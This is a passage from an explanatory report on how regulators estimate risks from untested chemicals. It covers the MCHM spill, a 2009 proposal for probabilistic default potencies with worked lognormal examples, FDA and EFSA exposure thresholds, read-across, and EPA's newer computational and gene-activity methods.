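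100 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10) = 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day

A child who weighs 10 kilograms and drinks a liter of water a day reaches that dose when the water contains 1 milligram per liter, or 1 part per million. CDC recommended this level on January 10, and officials began lifting the ban on January 13. On January 15, CDC advised pregnant women to consider drinking bottled water until tests no longer detected the chemical.

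That spring an independent panel started from the same rat study and arrived at 0.12 parts per million, about an eighth of CDC's level. The panel based its calculation on bottle-fed infants, who drink more for their weight, and allowed for what people absorb through the skin and breathe in while showering. The National Toxicology Program then tested MCHM and other chemicals from the spill. High doses of MCHM given to pregnant rats reduced the weight of their fetuses. The program concluded in 2016 that its results supported the level CDC had chosen.

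CDC meant its drinking-water level for a short exposure. To set a lifetime reference dose from the same rat study, EPA's method would have called for another uncertainty factor because the study was so short. A factor of 10 would have raised the total from 1,000 to 10,000, above EPA's limit of 3,000. So an ordinary assessment would probably have given MCHM no reference dose, even though CDC used the same study to set a level for Charleston within a day.

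### Two replacements for bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, an ingredient of plastics, can linings and the coating on shop receipts, mimics the hormone estrogen. As concern about it grew, many makers of receipt paper switched to bisphenol S, a similar chemical with far less toxicity data. The European Union restricted bisphenol A in receipt paper from January 2020. In January 2023, the European Chemicals Agency added bisphenol S to its list of substances of very high concern because it can damage reproduction and disrupts hormones. Under the calculation in the factory example, the switch would have removed all of bisphenol A's risk and added none.

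Tests went better for another replacement, a food-can lining that the coatings company Valspar made from tetramethyl bisphenol F. Valspar had outside scientists examine it, including Ana Soto of Tufts University, a prominent critic of bisphenol A. In 2017, she and her colleagues reported finding no estrogen-like activity in the new bisphenol or the coating. This cleared the material of the harm that had made people want a replacement, but other kinds of harm would need other tests.

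Structure alone would not have separated the two, since both are bisphenols.

### An untested chemical drawn at random

Researchers would have to test a random sample of chemicals to learn the true share of carcinogens, and nobody had done so when Gold and colleagues wrote. The nearest substitute is the set of 126 chemicals that the National Toxicology Program chose mostly for exposure or production. Carcinogens may be more or less common in this set than among the untested majority. Suspicious chemicals tend to get tested first, which would leave a safer remainder. But GAO found in 2005 that companies generally do not test new chemicals before submitting them to EPA, so a chemical may have raised no suspicion only because nobody has studied it.

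No comparable rate exists for harms other than cancer, and estimates for all harms together rest mostly on expert opinion. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund told Scientific American in 2010 that experience in Europe and Canada suggested 10 to 30 percent of US chemicals would need some additional control. His estimate is of how many chemicals need more regulation, which depends on exposure and the regulator's strictness as well as toxicity.

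Even a loose estimate is enough to rule out zero. Take the waste site from the previous section, with its two untested chemicals, C and D. If each has a 21 percent chance of causing cancer in rodents, and the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.79² ≈ 38 percent

At the overall rate of about one half, the probability that at least one of two chemicals is a carcinogen would be 75 percent. It would be somewhat lower if the chemicals resemble each other, because similar chemicals are more likely to be both harmful or both harmless. Chemicals at one site are often similar because they come from the same industrial process.

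None of this gives the official a cancer risk for C to add to the 5 in a million from A and B. The carcinogens in Gold and colleagues' database differ in potency by a factor of at least ten million, so the official could know that C is probably a carcinogen, or probably not, and still have almost no idea of its slope factor.

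## Building an explicit default from the chemicals already tested

An official who knows nothing about chemical C can still find out how potency varies among tested chemicals. The National Research Council's 2009 committee proposed that EPA use this variation as its default. Assessors would fill in an untested chemical's blank slope factor with a probability distribution, which shows the potencies the chemical might have and how likely each one is. They would narrow the distribution as they learned more about the chemical.

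### The committee's procedure

The committee described the approach in words, without a formula or a worked example. It amounts to five steps.

1. *Choose the health effects.* EPA selects cancer and whichever other harms researchers have studied in enough chemicals.
2. *Start from all tested chemicals.* The untested chemical gets the full distribution of their potencies, including a probability, estimated from data, that its potency is zero.
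3. *Sort by structure.* Assessors place the chemical in a group with similar structure and use that group's distribution. EPA already did something close to this when companies notified it of new industrial chemicals.
4. *Add short-term tests.* Quick tests put the chemical in a narrower category. US and international programs for high-volume chemicals used such categories to fill gaps in short-term data, and the committee thought the idea could extend to cancer potency.
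5. *Compare with close relatives.* Some chemicals clearly resemble well-studied ones, such as the dioxin-like compounds or the polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family found in soot and tar. Assessors can give these the narrowest distributions.

How precisely an assessor can estimate a chemical's risk depends on the data. The committee wanted estimates precise enough to be useful, based on information that EPA could gather on many chemicals. Several programs were already producing short-term test results that nobody knew how to turn into a cancer risk. In this scheme, such a result can shift the probabilities a little even if it doesn't settle whether the chemical is dangerous.

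One committee member, in an unsigned footnote, objected to EPA's habit of treating defaults as the opposite of data. Most defaults, this member wrote, are inferences "generally endorsed on account of the information". That would fairly describe a default potency for untested chemicals built from cancer studies of more than a thousand tested ones.

### A worked example

The starting distribution takes two lines to write down:

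potency = 0, with probability p

potency = a value drawn from a lognormal distribution, with probability 1 − p

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal distribution is a natural first choice for potencies because they differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

Suppose that p is 0.5, close to the share of tested chemicals that did not cause cancer in rodents. The other values in this example are invented. The carcinogens have a median potency of 0.01 per milligram per kilogram a day, with a standard deviation of 1 in base-10 logarithms, so about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the median, between 0.001 and 0.1. People take in 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram a day.

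| Figure taken from the distribution | Potency | Lifetime cancer risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.071 | 7 in 10 million |
| 95th percentile | 0.19 | 2 in a million |

The median is zero because half of the probability is at zero. An assessor who reported only the median would still be counting untested chemicals as zero risk, but on the basis of a calculation.

The mean comes from the standard formula for a lognormal distribution, which uses the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here 2.303:

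0.5 × 0.01 × e^(2.303² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.071

This mean is seven times the potency of the median carcinogen, even though half of the chemicals it averages have no potency. It is that high because the most potent 5 percent of all the chemicals account for about 85 percent of it.

Half of the chemicals are not carcinogens, so the 5% above the 95th percentile are the most potent tenth of the carcinogens, with potencies at least about 19 times the carcinogens' median. An agency's choice between the mean and a high percentile depends on how cautious it wants to be, but only means can simply be added together.

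At the waste site, chemicals A and B carried a risk of 5 in a million and the limit was 10. If people take in 0.00001 milligrams per kilogram a day of both C and D, the expected total is

5 + 0.7 + 0.7 = 6.4 in a million

and the water still passes. At ten times that intake, C and D add 7 each, the total is 19, and it fails.

The default also changes the choice of solvent in the factory example. If the neighbors would take in 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day of the untested solvent, the expected number of cancers among 200,000 people is about 1.4. Switching to it would prevent 0.6 cancers on average, rather than the two calculated when its missing risk estimate was counted as zero. The tested solvent, which carries a risk of 2 in a million, would prevent 1.6 and becomes the better choice.

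### What a negative short-term test changes

Now suppose that chemical C goes through a short-term test that detects 70 percent of carcinogens and correctly clears 70 percent of other chemicals. Of 1,000 chemicals like C, 500 are carcinogens and the test misses 150 of them. It clears 350 of the other 500. So 500 chemicals test negative, and 350 of those are harmless:

p = 350 ÷ 500 = 0.7

After a negative test, the mean risk falls from about 7 to about 4 in 10 million, still well above the zero that an official might be tempted to enter. A positive result would have lowered p to 0.3 and raised the mean risk to about 10 in 10 million.

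The calculation assumes that the test misses strong carcinogens as often as weak ones. If the test caught strong ones more reliably, a negative result would lower the mean further, because strong carcinogens account for most of the mean. Some real tests are less informative than the invented one. In the database that Gold and colleagues reviewed, 49 percent of the non-mutagens caused cancer in rodents, so a negative mutation test on a similar chemical would leave p at about 0.51.

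### Errors in p and in the spread

The committee's first reservation was that researchers tend to test the chemicals they already suspect, the selection problem described earlier. Its remedy was to estimate the probability of zero potency from data, so much of the correction depends on the estimate of p. The next table changes only p from the example and gives risks per 10 million people. The first two rows use the National Toxicology Program's overall rate of positive results and its rate for chemicals chosen mostly for exposure or production.

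| Share that cause cancer | p | Mean risk | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.48 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 21% | 0.79 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0 |

The mean is proportional to the share of carcinogens. Assuming a share of 52 percent when the true share is 21 percent overstates the mean by a factor of 2.5, which is modest next to the other uncertainties in a cancer assessment. The 95th percentile is less stable, falling below the mean when one chemical in ten is a carcinogen and to zero when one in 20 is. An agency that adopted the 95th percentile to be cautious could still end up with a default of zero for a group in which carcinogens are rare.

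Correcting p solves only part of the selection problem. If researchers chose chemicals to test partly because they resembled strong carcinogens, the potencies of those that tested positive would also be too high to represent untested chemicals.

The spread of the distribution matters more than p. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 more than triples the mean risk, to about 23 in 10 million, but leaves the median carcinogen unchanged. The larger standard deviation may be more realistic, because the carcinogens in Gold and colleagues' database span a ten million-fold range, while several hundred drawn from the distribution in the example would typically span only a million-fold or a little more.

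Finkel (2015), in a talk to EPA, pointed out that nobody can estimate the mean of such a lopsided distribution accurately without first mapping its tail. The data are thinnest in the tail, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Crump, Chiu and Subramaniam (2009), in *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk*, criticized another proposal in the 2009 report, which used lognormal curves for differences in susceptibility among people. At a dose where the committee's curve gave a risk of 1 in 100,000, a different curve gave 1 in 100, although the two agreed fairly closely over most of the observable range. They also fitted three types of curve to 198 sets of human data, and the lognormal fit best for only 38.

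### Using short-term toxicity to predict cancer potency

Because the tail has so much influence, evidence that a chemical is not extremely potent is especially useful. The committee hoped to get some from ordinary poisoning tests. The most common measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half of the animals, which is available for many chemicals that have never been tested for cancer. In the 1980s Lauren Zeise, Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson of Harvard found that chemicals with a low LD50 tend to be potent carcinogens. The 2009 committee, which included Zeise, cited their work.

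The correlation between toxicity and cancer potency puzzled Whipple (1985), an energy researcher who understood that toxicologists generally considered the mechanisms of poisoning and cancer unrelated. He asked in *Toxicity and Carcinogenicity* what the correlation meant, and Zeise and colleagues replied that they did not know. They had looked at about 200 results from animal cancer studies and noticed that weak poisons were rarely potent carcinogens. No chemical seemed to combine the low toxicity of saccharin with the cancer potency of dioxin.

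One possible reason, they suggested, is that a chemical has to be absorbed and carried around the body before it can do either kind of harm. Another is the extra cell division that Gold and colleagues later blamed for tumors at high doses. Zeise and colleagues doubted that cell division was the whole explanation, because the few very large experiments that included low doses had given much the same potencies as the standard studies.

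They also reported that in male rats, 61 of 131 chemicals (47 percent) caused cancer when tested at visibly toxic doses, compared with 8 of 57 (14 percent) at doses that did not reduce the animals' weight or survival. A chemical in the second group may have seemed harmless because the researchers gave too little of it, so these figures are poor evidence that less toxic chemicals are less likely to cause cancer.

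### How the choice of dose creates part of the correlation

In *Some tautologous aspects of the comparison of carcinogenic potency*, Bernstein, Gold and colleagues (1985) argued that much of the apparent agreement between cancer potencies in rats and in mice comes from the design of the studies. Researchers set the top dose close to the animals' maximum tolerated dose, so a study can measure only a limited range of potencies. The same argument applies to the apparent agreement between toxicity and cancer potency.

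Suppose that 50 rats receive a top dose D, that 50 untreated rats develop no tumors, and that the chance of a tumor is 1 − e^(−potency × dose). Five tumors are the fewest that would be statistically significant. At the other extreme, if all 50 rats have tumors, the best estimate of potency is infinite, so the highest count that gives a usable figure is 49:

5 of 50: potency = −ln(0.90) ÷ D ≈ 0.105 ÷ D

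49 of 50: potency = −ln(0.02) ÷ D ≈ 3.9 ÷ D

This study can measure potencies only within a 37-fold band, and the highest dose that rats tolerate determines where that band lies. The band runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 for a poison that rats tolerate only up to 1 milligram per kilogram a day, and from about 0.0001 to 0.004 for a mild substance that they tolerate up to 1,000. Tolerated doses vary by far more than 37-fold, so if researchers plot only the chemicals with measurable potencies, strong poisons will appear to be strong carcinogens even if toxicity and carcinogenicity are unrelated.

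Real data show the expected pattern. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), a graph of 191 carcinogens plots the dose that gives tumors to half of the animals against the highest dose tested. No chemical lies more than about tenfold from the fitted line, and the correlation is between 0.82 and 0.95, depending on the model used to calculate potency. Someone unaware of the band could easily mistake this for a biological law. In *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?*, Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993) built statistical models in which the agreement between rats and mice came entirely from study design. Comparing the models with the data, they estimated that design accounts for at least 80 percent of the correlation between the two species.

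Zeise and colleagues accepted part of this. They had left out chemicals with no significant increase in tumors because they wanted to know how potent a chemical might be at worst. But they argued that the gap at the top of the graph was different, because nobody had removed any chemicals from it. A very potent carcinogen with low toxicity would have given tumors to every dosed animal, which did not happen in any of the studies. When they randomly shuffled the potencies among the doses, many more chemicals fell in the gap than in the real data.

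That defense does not apply to the lower edge of the band. *The Relationship Between Carcinogenic Potency and Maximum Tolerated Dose* (Goodman, Shlyakhter and Wilson, 1991) describes the chemicals missing there as highly toxic but only weakly carcinogenic ones that would not produce detectable extra tumors in 50 to 100 animals.

Short-term toxicity therefore gives fairly good evidence of how potent a carcinogen a chemical could be, but much weaker evidence of whether it causes cancer at all. An upper limit on potency is useful for the default even by itself. Suppose chemical C's tolerated dose is 100 milligrams per kilogram a day. If C is a carcinogen, its potency probably lies between 0.001 and 0.04. A narrower lognormal distribution can then replace the wide one, with a median of about 0.006, the middle of that range on a log scale, and 95 percent of carcinogens within the range. With p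 still at 0.5, the mean risk falls from 7 in 10 million to about 0.5 in 10 million.

The median potency of a carcinogen has fallen only from 0.01 to 0.006, but the mean risk is about 15 times lower because the band no longer includes the extreme potencies. The negative test in the earlier example reduced the mean risk by less than half. In practice the reduction would be smaller than 15 times, because an assessor with only an LD50 has to estimate the tolerated dose from it, which widens the band again.

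### Whether any potency is really zero

A chemical too weak to produce detectable tumors counts as a zero in the committee's distribution, although its true potency may be small rather than zero. Wilson (2010), in *What to Do about "Unknown Risks"*, recommended dropping the division between carcinogens and noncarcinogens. He would give every chemical a potency, with an upper limit where appropriate, and use "noncarcinogen" only for a substance whose potency nobody has yet distinguished from zero. He recalled that one prominent scientist at first called this the stupidest idea he had ever heard, but later relented.

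The difference has little effect on the mean for mild substances. As calculated earlier, a study in which 50 rats receive 100 milligrams per kilogram a day and develop no tumors cannot rule out a potency of up to 0.00058. If every "zero" in the example had that potency, the mean would rise only from 0.0708 to 0.0711. But for poisons that rats tolerate only up to 1 milligram per kilogram a day, a study of the same size could not rule out a potency of up to 0.058, and the mean could rise by about 40 percent. An agency that keeps a probability of zero should be most careful about doing so for the strongest poisons, because a negative study of them rules out the least.

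### Harms other than cancer

The committee doubted that there were enough data to build distributions for many of the most concerning effects, including harm to the developing brain, the immune system and reproduction. This is largely why it allowed 10 to 20 years for the full system.

Even a chemical with good studies of these harms may have no potency figure. Joseph Rodricks and Jonathan Levy, two members of the committee, pointed out in a 2013 article for toxicologists that EPA's usual method for harms other than cancer yields a reference dose but no estimate of risk. A distribution of reference doses could show whether an untested chemical is likely to exceed a limit. To predict how many people the chemical would harm, EPA would also need to estimate risk for every kind of harm, a change the 2009 report recommended and EPA was considering. If EPA introduced a default for cancer alone,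 the blanks for other harms would remain, and an official might overlook them more easily once the cancer column was full.

A 2007 Council report urged toxicologists to move from studying diseases in animals to measuring early changes in human cells, which is faster. Rodricks and Levy supported the new methods but warned that a change in a cell is hard to connect with the number of people who fall ill, a number the 2009 committee's approach requires. Researchers can use a cell test to narrow a potency distribution only after they have run it on enough chemicals of known potency to see how well its results match.

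### What committee members said later

Four years after the proposal, two of its sponsors, Rodricks and Levy, described the treatment of untested chemicals as a kind of hidden default and asked toxicologists what should guide its replacement. They offered no answer of their own, so they still regarded the scientific basis of the new default as an open question.

John Balbus, another member, suggested more tentatively at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Models for Environmental Risk Assessment and Exposure Science* that zero might be a good default, or that perhaps an unknown chemical should have "some kind of average risk". An average for the chemical's class would be much simpler than the committee's distributions, but it would hide how uncertain the figure was. In a lopsided distribution, the average also depends heavily on a few extreme chemicals.

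Joshua Cohen, also a committee member, and George Gray, who had briefed the committee as an EPA official, wrote a comment in Nature urging EPA to work faster and to deal with uncertainty (*Rethink chemical risk assessments*, Gray and Cohen, 2012). In a passage that Finkel quoted to EPA, they recommended using available techniques for chemicals with few data, and judged rough estimates "often sufficient for policy-making". Their argument supports having some number, whether it comes from the committee's methods or simpler ones.

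In *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand*, Finkel and Gray (2021) went further, arguing that EPA should publish provisional potency values first, labeled as provisional and with their uncertainty, and improve them later through full assessments. They acknowledged the criticism that study design creates some of the correlations behind such values, but replied that existing practice is even more arbitrary because it is certain to miss harmful chemicals and hides those errors. Provisional values would overstate some risks, but people could see the figures and dispute them. This argument is persuasive for using provisional values instead of zero, but it is less helpful for choosing between two provisional methods that disagree.

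Their main example was a chemical with plenty of data. The solvent 1-bromopropane had enough animal data for an estimate of reproductive risk by 2003, evidence of nerve damage in workers by 2004, and a clearly positive cancer study by 2009. EPA was still completing its assessment in 2020. In the cancer study, 9 of 50 female mice that breathed 62.5 parts per million developed lung tumors, compared with 1 of 50 unexposed mice. A straight line through that result takes one line of arithmetic:

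(9 − 1) ÷ 50 ÷ 62.5 ≈ 0.0026 per part per million

Finkel's own figure was about 0.002. According to Finkel and Gray, US workers were breathing an average of about 60 parts per million, almost the same concentration as the mice.

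## Methods now used to estimate the toxicity of untested chemicals

Regulators in the US and Europe now have several ways to set an exposure cut-off or estimate a harmful dose for a chemical that nobody has fully tested. The oldest method, which European agencies routinely use, sets a cut-off but does not estimate the chemical's toxicity. Newer methods estimate a harmful dose from related chemicals, from existing or very short animal studies, or from the chemical's structure alone.

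### FDA's rule for food packaging

The cut-off method originated with food packaging. Traces of many substances pass from packaging into food, and US law treats them as food additives, which normally need an extensive review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1979 a federal court ruled that FDA could exempt a substance if too little of it reached food to matter for health. FDA delayed using this power for years because it had no data showing what amount was small enough.

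FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) set the threshold at 0.5 parts per billion of the diet. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) equates this to 1.5 micrograms a day for a person who eats and drinks 3 kilograms daily.

To set the level, FDA plotted the potencies of 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals. On a log scale they formed a bell curve, and at 0.5 parts per billion most would pose a lifetime cancer risk below one in a million. FDA stated its assumptions that the 477 represented all carcinogens, known and unknown, and that an unstudied substance was very unlikely to be both a carcinogen and far more potent than usual. It expected the level to protect against other harms too, because they usually appear at higher doses than cancer does. Of 220 chemicals fed to animals for two years, only five, all pesticides, caused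 toxic effects other than cancer below 1,000 parts per billion, and none did below 100.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Suppose that half of all carcinogens exceeded one in a million at this level, the largest share that "most" allows, and that 21 percent of untested substances were carcinogens, the National Toxicology Program's rate for chemicals chosen mainly for exposure. Then

0.5 × 21% ≈ 10 percent

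of the exempted substances would exceed it, if people consumed each at the full 0.5 parts per billion.

Packaging companies wanted a higher level. One commenter proposed basing it on the mean of the carcinogens' TD50s. A carcinogen's TD50 is the dose that gives tumors to half of the animals. FDA refused because weak carcinogens have high TD50s and would dominate the mean. For example, two carcinogens with TD50s of 1 and 1,000 have a mean TD50 of about 500. Averaging their potencies, which are inversely proportional to their TD50s, gives a figure equivalent to a TD50 of about 2.

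Other commenters asked for a higher level for substances that do not cause mutations and are toxic to animals only at large doses. FDA was willing to consider this if someone firmly established that carcinogens of this kind are weaker. The exemption is still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

### The threshold of toxicological concern

The FDA used one exposure level for everything, whereas the threshold of toxicological concern is a set of levels, each derived from tested chemicals of a certain type. An untested chemical gets low priority if exposure to it is below the level for its type. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the version that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires in its own work.

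Assessors first sort the chemical by asking up to 33 questions, mostly about its structure. Class I is for simple structures that the body breaks down efficiently. Class III is for structures that give no reason to presume safety or that suggest toxicity, and Class II lies between them. The cut-offs come from 613 chemicals that Munro and colleagues compiled in 1996. For each chemical they took the lowest no-effect dose, from the most sensitive species, sex and effect. They then found the dose below which 5 percent of the chemicals in each class fell, and divided it by the usual factor of 100. For Class III:

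0.15 milligrams ÷ 100 = 1.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day

| Type of chemical | Cut-off (micrograms per kilogram a day) | For a 60-kilogram person (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | 30 | 1,800 |
| Class II | 9 | 540 |
| Class III | 1.5 | 90 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | 0.3 | 18 |
| Possible DNA-damaging mutagens or carcinogens | 0.0025 | 0.15 |

Organophosphates and carbamates, which include many insecticides, have a separate value because organophosphates harm the nervous system at unusually low doses. The value for DNA-damaging substances comes from the database of cancer studies that Gold and colleagues reviewed.

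In each of the three classes, 95 percent of the tested chemicals have a no-effect dose at least 100 times the cut-off. The other 5 percent, about 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III, have a smaller margin but would not necessarily harm anyone. The Class II figure is less certain because it is based on only 28 chemicals, 5 percent of which is between one and two. For this reason, EFSA's scientific committee advised in 2012 that Class II chemicals be treated as Class III, but it later restored the separate value.

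EFSA does not apply cut-offs to some chemicals. It excludes metals and other inorganic substances, proteins, nanomaterials, radioactive substances and organosilicon compounds because the databases do not represent them. It also excludes steroids, substances that build up in the body, and several families of very potent carcinogens, such as those resembling aflatoxin, because the cut-offs might not protect people from them. But it readmitted the hydrazines after finding that only 2 of 57 would pose a cancer risk above one in a million at the strictest cut-off.

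### The cut-offs applied to chemical C

At the waste site in the earlier sections, people took in 0.00001 milligrams (0.01 micrograms) of chemical C per kilogram of body weight a day. An assessor following EFSA's steps would check that C is not in an excluded group and that food law does not require toxicity data on it. They would then look for signs that C could damage DNA, using any test results, data on similar chemicals and at least two independent computer models.

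If there are no such signs and C falls in Class III, the exposure is far below the cut-off:

1.5 ÷ 0.01 = 150 times below

EFSA would conclude that harm is unlikely and give C a low priority. If the evidence does point to DNA damage, the same exposure is too high:

0.01 ÷ 0.0025 = 4 times above

C then needs an assessment of its own.

An official who sets C aside because its exposure is 150 times below the cut-off does so openly. The record includes C's exposure, its class, the cut-off and the 613 chemicals used to set it, so a toxicologist who thinks C is in the wrong class can challenge the decision. The decision also depends on how much people take in. At 200 times the exposure, C would exceed the Class III cut-off, whereas under the untested-chemical assumption it would add nothing to the total at any exposure. But the check doesn't produce an estimate of C's cancer risk, so an official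 who goes on to add up risks at the site still needs a value for C.

### Checks on the cut-offs and their current use

Reilly and colleagues recalculated two of the cut-offs from 329 chemicals in EFSA's database. *Application of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern (TTC) in Food Safety* reports their result for Class III as 87 micrograms per person a day, almost the same as the original 90. For Class I, the recalculated figure was 1,000, compared with the original 1,800. Its 90 percent confidence interval ran from 187 to 2,190, so the original may be right or several times too high. In another check, *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* calculated a Class III cut-off using only carcinogens that do not damage DNA. The result was 2 micrograms per kilogram a day, close to the standard 1.5.

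An assessor can also put a chemical in the wrong class. According to More and colleagues, two software programs, or two experts using the same program, may classify the same chemical differently. Mistakenly putting a Class III chemical in Class I raises its cut-off twentyfold.

Becker, Hays and colleagues (2012), in *Development of Screening Tools for the Interpretation of Chemical Biomonitoring Data*, suggested using the cut-offs to decide which chemicals to stop measuring in people's blood and urine. Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association. A Class III chemical could be dropped if even the more heavily exposed people took in far less than 90 micrograms a day. This would save money, but once measurements stopped, nobody would notice if exposure later rose above the cut-off.

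The method is in everyday use in Europe. *Recent Trends and Challenges on the Non-Targeted Analysis and Risk Assessment* describes it as widely adopted for substances that end up unintentionally in plastic food packaging. EU Transition Pathways' *EFSA updates scientific guidance* reports that EFSA's 2026 guidance for food additive applications includes it. In November 2026, EFSA's *Alternaria toxins in food and feed* concluded that five of eight toxins made by a common group of molds damage DNA. Food Safety Magazine reported that people's exposure to some of them exceeded the cut-off for DNA-damaging substances. This means that EFSA cannot dismiss those toxins on the basis of low exposure, but it does not show that they are harming anyone.

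### Read-across and prediction from structure

Read-across means estimating a substance's toxicity from tested substances with similar structures. EPA has used it for some of the provisional toxicity values it prepares for Superfund sites. Its experts choose a closely related chemical with good data and use that chemical's dose-response results in place of the missing ones.

In 2019 George Helman, Grace Patlewicz and Imran Shah tested an automated version at EPA on 1,014 chemicals whose toxicity was already known. For each one, a computer program found up to ten tested chemicals with the most similar structures and predicted the lowest harmful dose from theirs. The predictions explained 23 percent of the variation in doses that caused general damage to the body, and 14 percent for harm to reproduction. Explaining 23 percent of the variation reduces the typical error to

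√(1 − 0.23) ≈ 0.88

of what it would be if the program had guessed the overall average every time. The improvement is only 12 percent.

When Helman and colleagues looked within clusters of structurally similar chemicals, the predictions for general damage explained 73 percent of the variation on average, roughly halving the typical error. Read-across is therefore useful mainly for chemicals with well-studied close relatives. Even then, a relative can mislead, as the two replacements for bisphenol A showed.

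Structure-based models look for patterns across many tested chemicals instead of relying on a few similar ones. Predicting whether a chemical damages DNA is one of their most developed uses, because researchers understand the mechanism and have plenty of data. EFSA asks for two models built from different data or by different methods, so that they are less likely to share an error. It also warns against trusting a prediction when the chemical's structure is unlike those used to build the model, which may well be the case for an untested chemical.

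### Reference doses from studies that nobody has assessed

In its December 2024 draft, EPA proposed using a computer to derive reference doses from animal studies it had never assessed. The agency called the result a database-calibrated assessment product. The calculation has four main steps.

1. *Collect the results.* The chemical needs at least five sets of results from studies in which animals or people swallowed repeated doses. Males and females count separately, as do parents and offspring, so a single reproduction study can supply four sets.
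2. *Convert each result to a lifetime human dose.* Suppose that rats showed no ill effect at 30 milligrams per kilogram a day in a 90-day study. EPA divides by 2 for the short study and by 5.6 for the difference in body size. It then multiplies by 3, because the dose that would cause a small measurable effect is probably higher than the one that caused none. The result is about 8.
3. *Fit a lognormal curve and read off its 18th percentile.* EPA tried different percentiles on 193 chemicals that experts had already assessed, and the 18th came closest to the doses the experts had chosen.
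4. *Allow for uncertainty.* EPA lowers the dose to allow for errors in the earlier steps, then divides by 10 for differences among people and by another 10 for gaps and possible flaws in the data.

If the converted doses have a median of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day and a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 logarithms, their 18th percentile is about 3.5. In the group of 89 chemicals for which EPA compared the new values with its existing reference doses, step 4 typically divided the dose by 1,756 in all. That would give

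3.5 ÷ 1,756 ≈ 0.002 milligrams per kilogram a day

For the 193 chemicals, the 18th percentile typically differed from the experts' dose by a factor of about four. EPA noted that repeated animal studies of the same chemical disagree by a similar amount, so a more sophisticated formula might not be much more accurate. After allowances for uncertainty, 87 percent of the new values were lower than EPA's existing reference doses, and so more cautious. A little over half were within a factor of ten of the existing doses, and 98 percent were within a factor of 100.

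The method's biggest limitation is that it works only for chemicals that somebody has already tested. About 1,100 chemicals qualified, enough to nearly triple the number with assessments, but that equals only about 4 percent of the industrial chemicals on the public list. The method doesn't cover cancer or inhaled chemicals. The value it produces isn't tied to any particular harm, and nobody formally judges the quality of the studies behind it.

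The draft was meant for review by outside scientists and was not EPA policy. EPA planned to publish the 1,100 assessments over about a year, but in July 2025 it announced that it was closing its Office of Research and Development, which had developed the method.

### Five-day studies of gene activity

The same office developed a method for chemicals with no usable toxicity data, called the EPA transcriptomic assessment product. Laboratory staff give rats a range of doses for five days, then measure which genes have become more or less active in the animals' organs. Assessors then divide the lowest dose that changes the activity of a group of related genes by uncertainty factors to get a reference value. EPA aimed to finish each assessment in nine months, compared with at least 18 for a traditional one.

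The method depends on gene activity changing at about the dose that would eventually cause disease. In 2020 William Gwinn and colleagues tested this with 18 chemicals, most of which the National Toxicology Program had already put through two-year studies. They dosed male rats with each chemical at eight to ten levels for five days and examined the liver and kidneys. For many of the chemicals, the lowest dose that changed gene activity was within a factor of five of the lowest dose that damaged tissue in the longer studies.

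That is impressive for a five-day study, although 18 chemicals is a small sample. A change in gene activity may also be harmless, as when the liver makes more of an enzyme that breaks the chemical down.

### Machine-learned estimates for thousands of chemicals

Short studies take only nine months each, but they still will not cover tens of thousands of chemicals soon. In 2024, Jacob Kvasnicka and colleagues published a way to estimate harmful doses from a chemical's structure alone. Their first set of models predicts a chemical's physical and biological properties from its structure. A second set predicts a harmful dose from those properties. These models were trained on animal results for general harm from 1,791 chemicals and for harm to reproduction and development from 2,228.

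The models' typical error was less than a factor of ten on chemicals left out of training. The researchers then applied the models to 34,046 chemicals likely to be in the environment. They compared the predicted doses with estimates of typical exposure and found several hundred chemicals of high concern and several thousand of moderate concern. An agency could use such a list to decide what to test first.

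A typical error of less than tenfold still leaves wide limits for any one chemical. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 in base-10 logarithms, or about a factor of six. A 95 percent prediction interval then extends by a factor of

10^(1.96 × 0.8) ≈ 37

in each direction. A predicted harmful dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram a day could really be anything from about 0.3 to 370.

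Researchers can also use a technique called conformal prediction, which constructs the interval without assuming a bell curve. They set aside some tested chemicals, predict their toxicity and compare the predictions with the test results. If 95 percent of the predictions are within a factor of 40, each new prediction gets an interval of 40-fold either way. This works if the new chemicals are like the ones set aside. Untested chemicals may not be, because of the selection problem described earlier, so the true toxicity could fall inside the interval for fewer than 95 percent of them.

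A prediction with an interval is the nearest of these methods to the distribution that the 2009 committee wanted for an untested chemical. The interval could also narrow with new data. Suppose that a five-day study of the same chemical has an error of 0.5 on the log scale, independent of the error in the computer prediction. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a combined error of

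1 ÷ √(1/0.8² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 0.42

and the 95 percent interval shrinks from 37-fold to about 7-fold in each direction.

Under EPA's database method, a chemical with dozens of results gets nearly as large a reduction for uncertainty as one with five. The total reduction ranged only from 1,467 to 2,844 across the 89 chemicals, because most of it is the same for every chemical. In EPA's traditional assessments of 56 of the same chemicals, the combined uncertainty factor ranged from 3 to 10,000. When experts complete a full assessment, EPA would withdraw the automatic value instead of updating it.

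These methods match the 2009 proposal least well for cancer, where the committee thought EPA could start. EPA's two products and Kvasnicka's models estimate doses for other harms, and the threshold of toxicological concern uses cancer potencies only to set a cut-off. An official could use these methods to fill in a reference dose for chemical C, or to set C aside, but would still have no slope factor for it.

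### Adding surrogate values in a mixture

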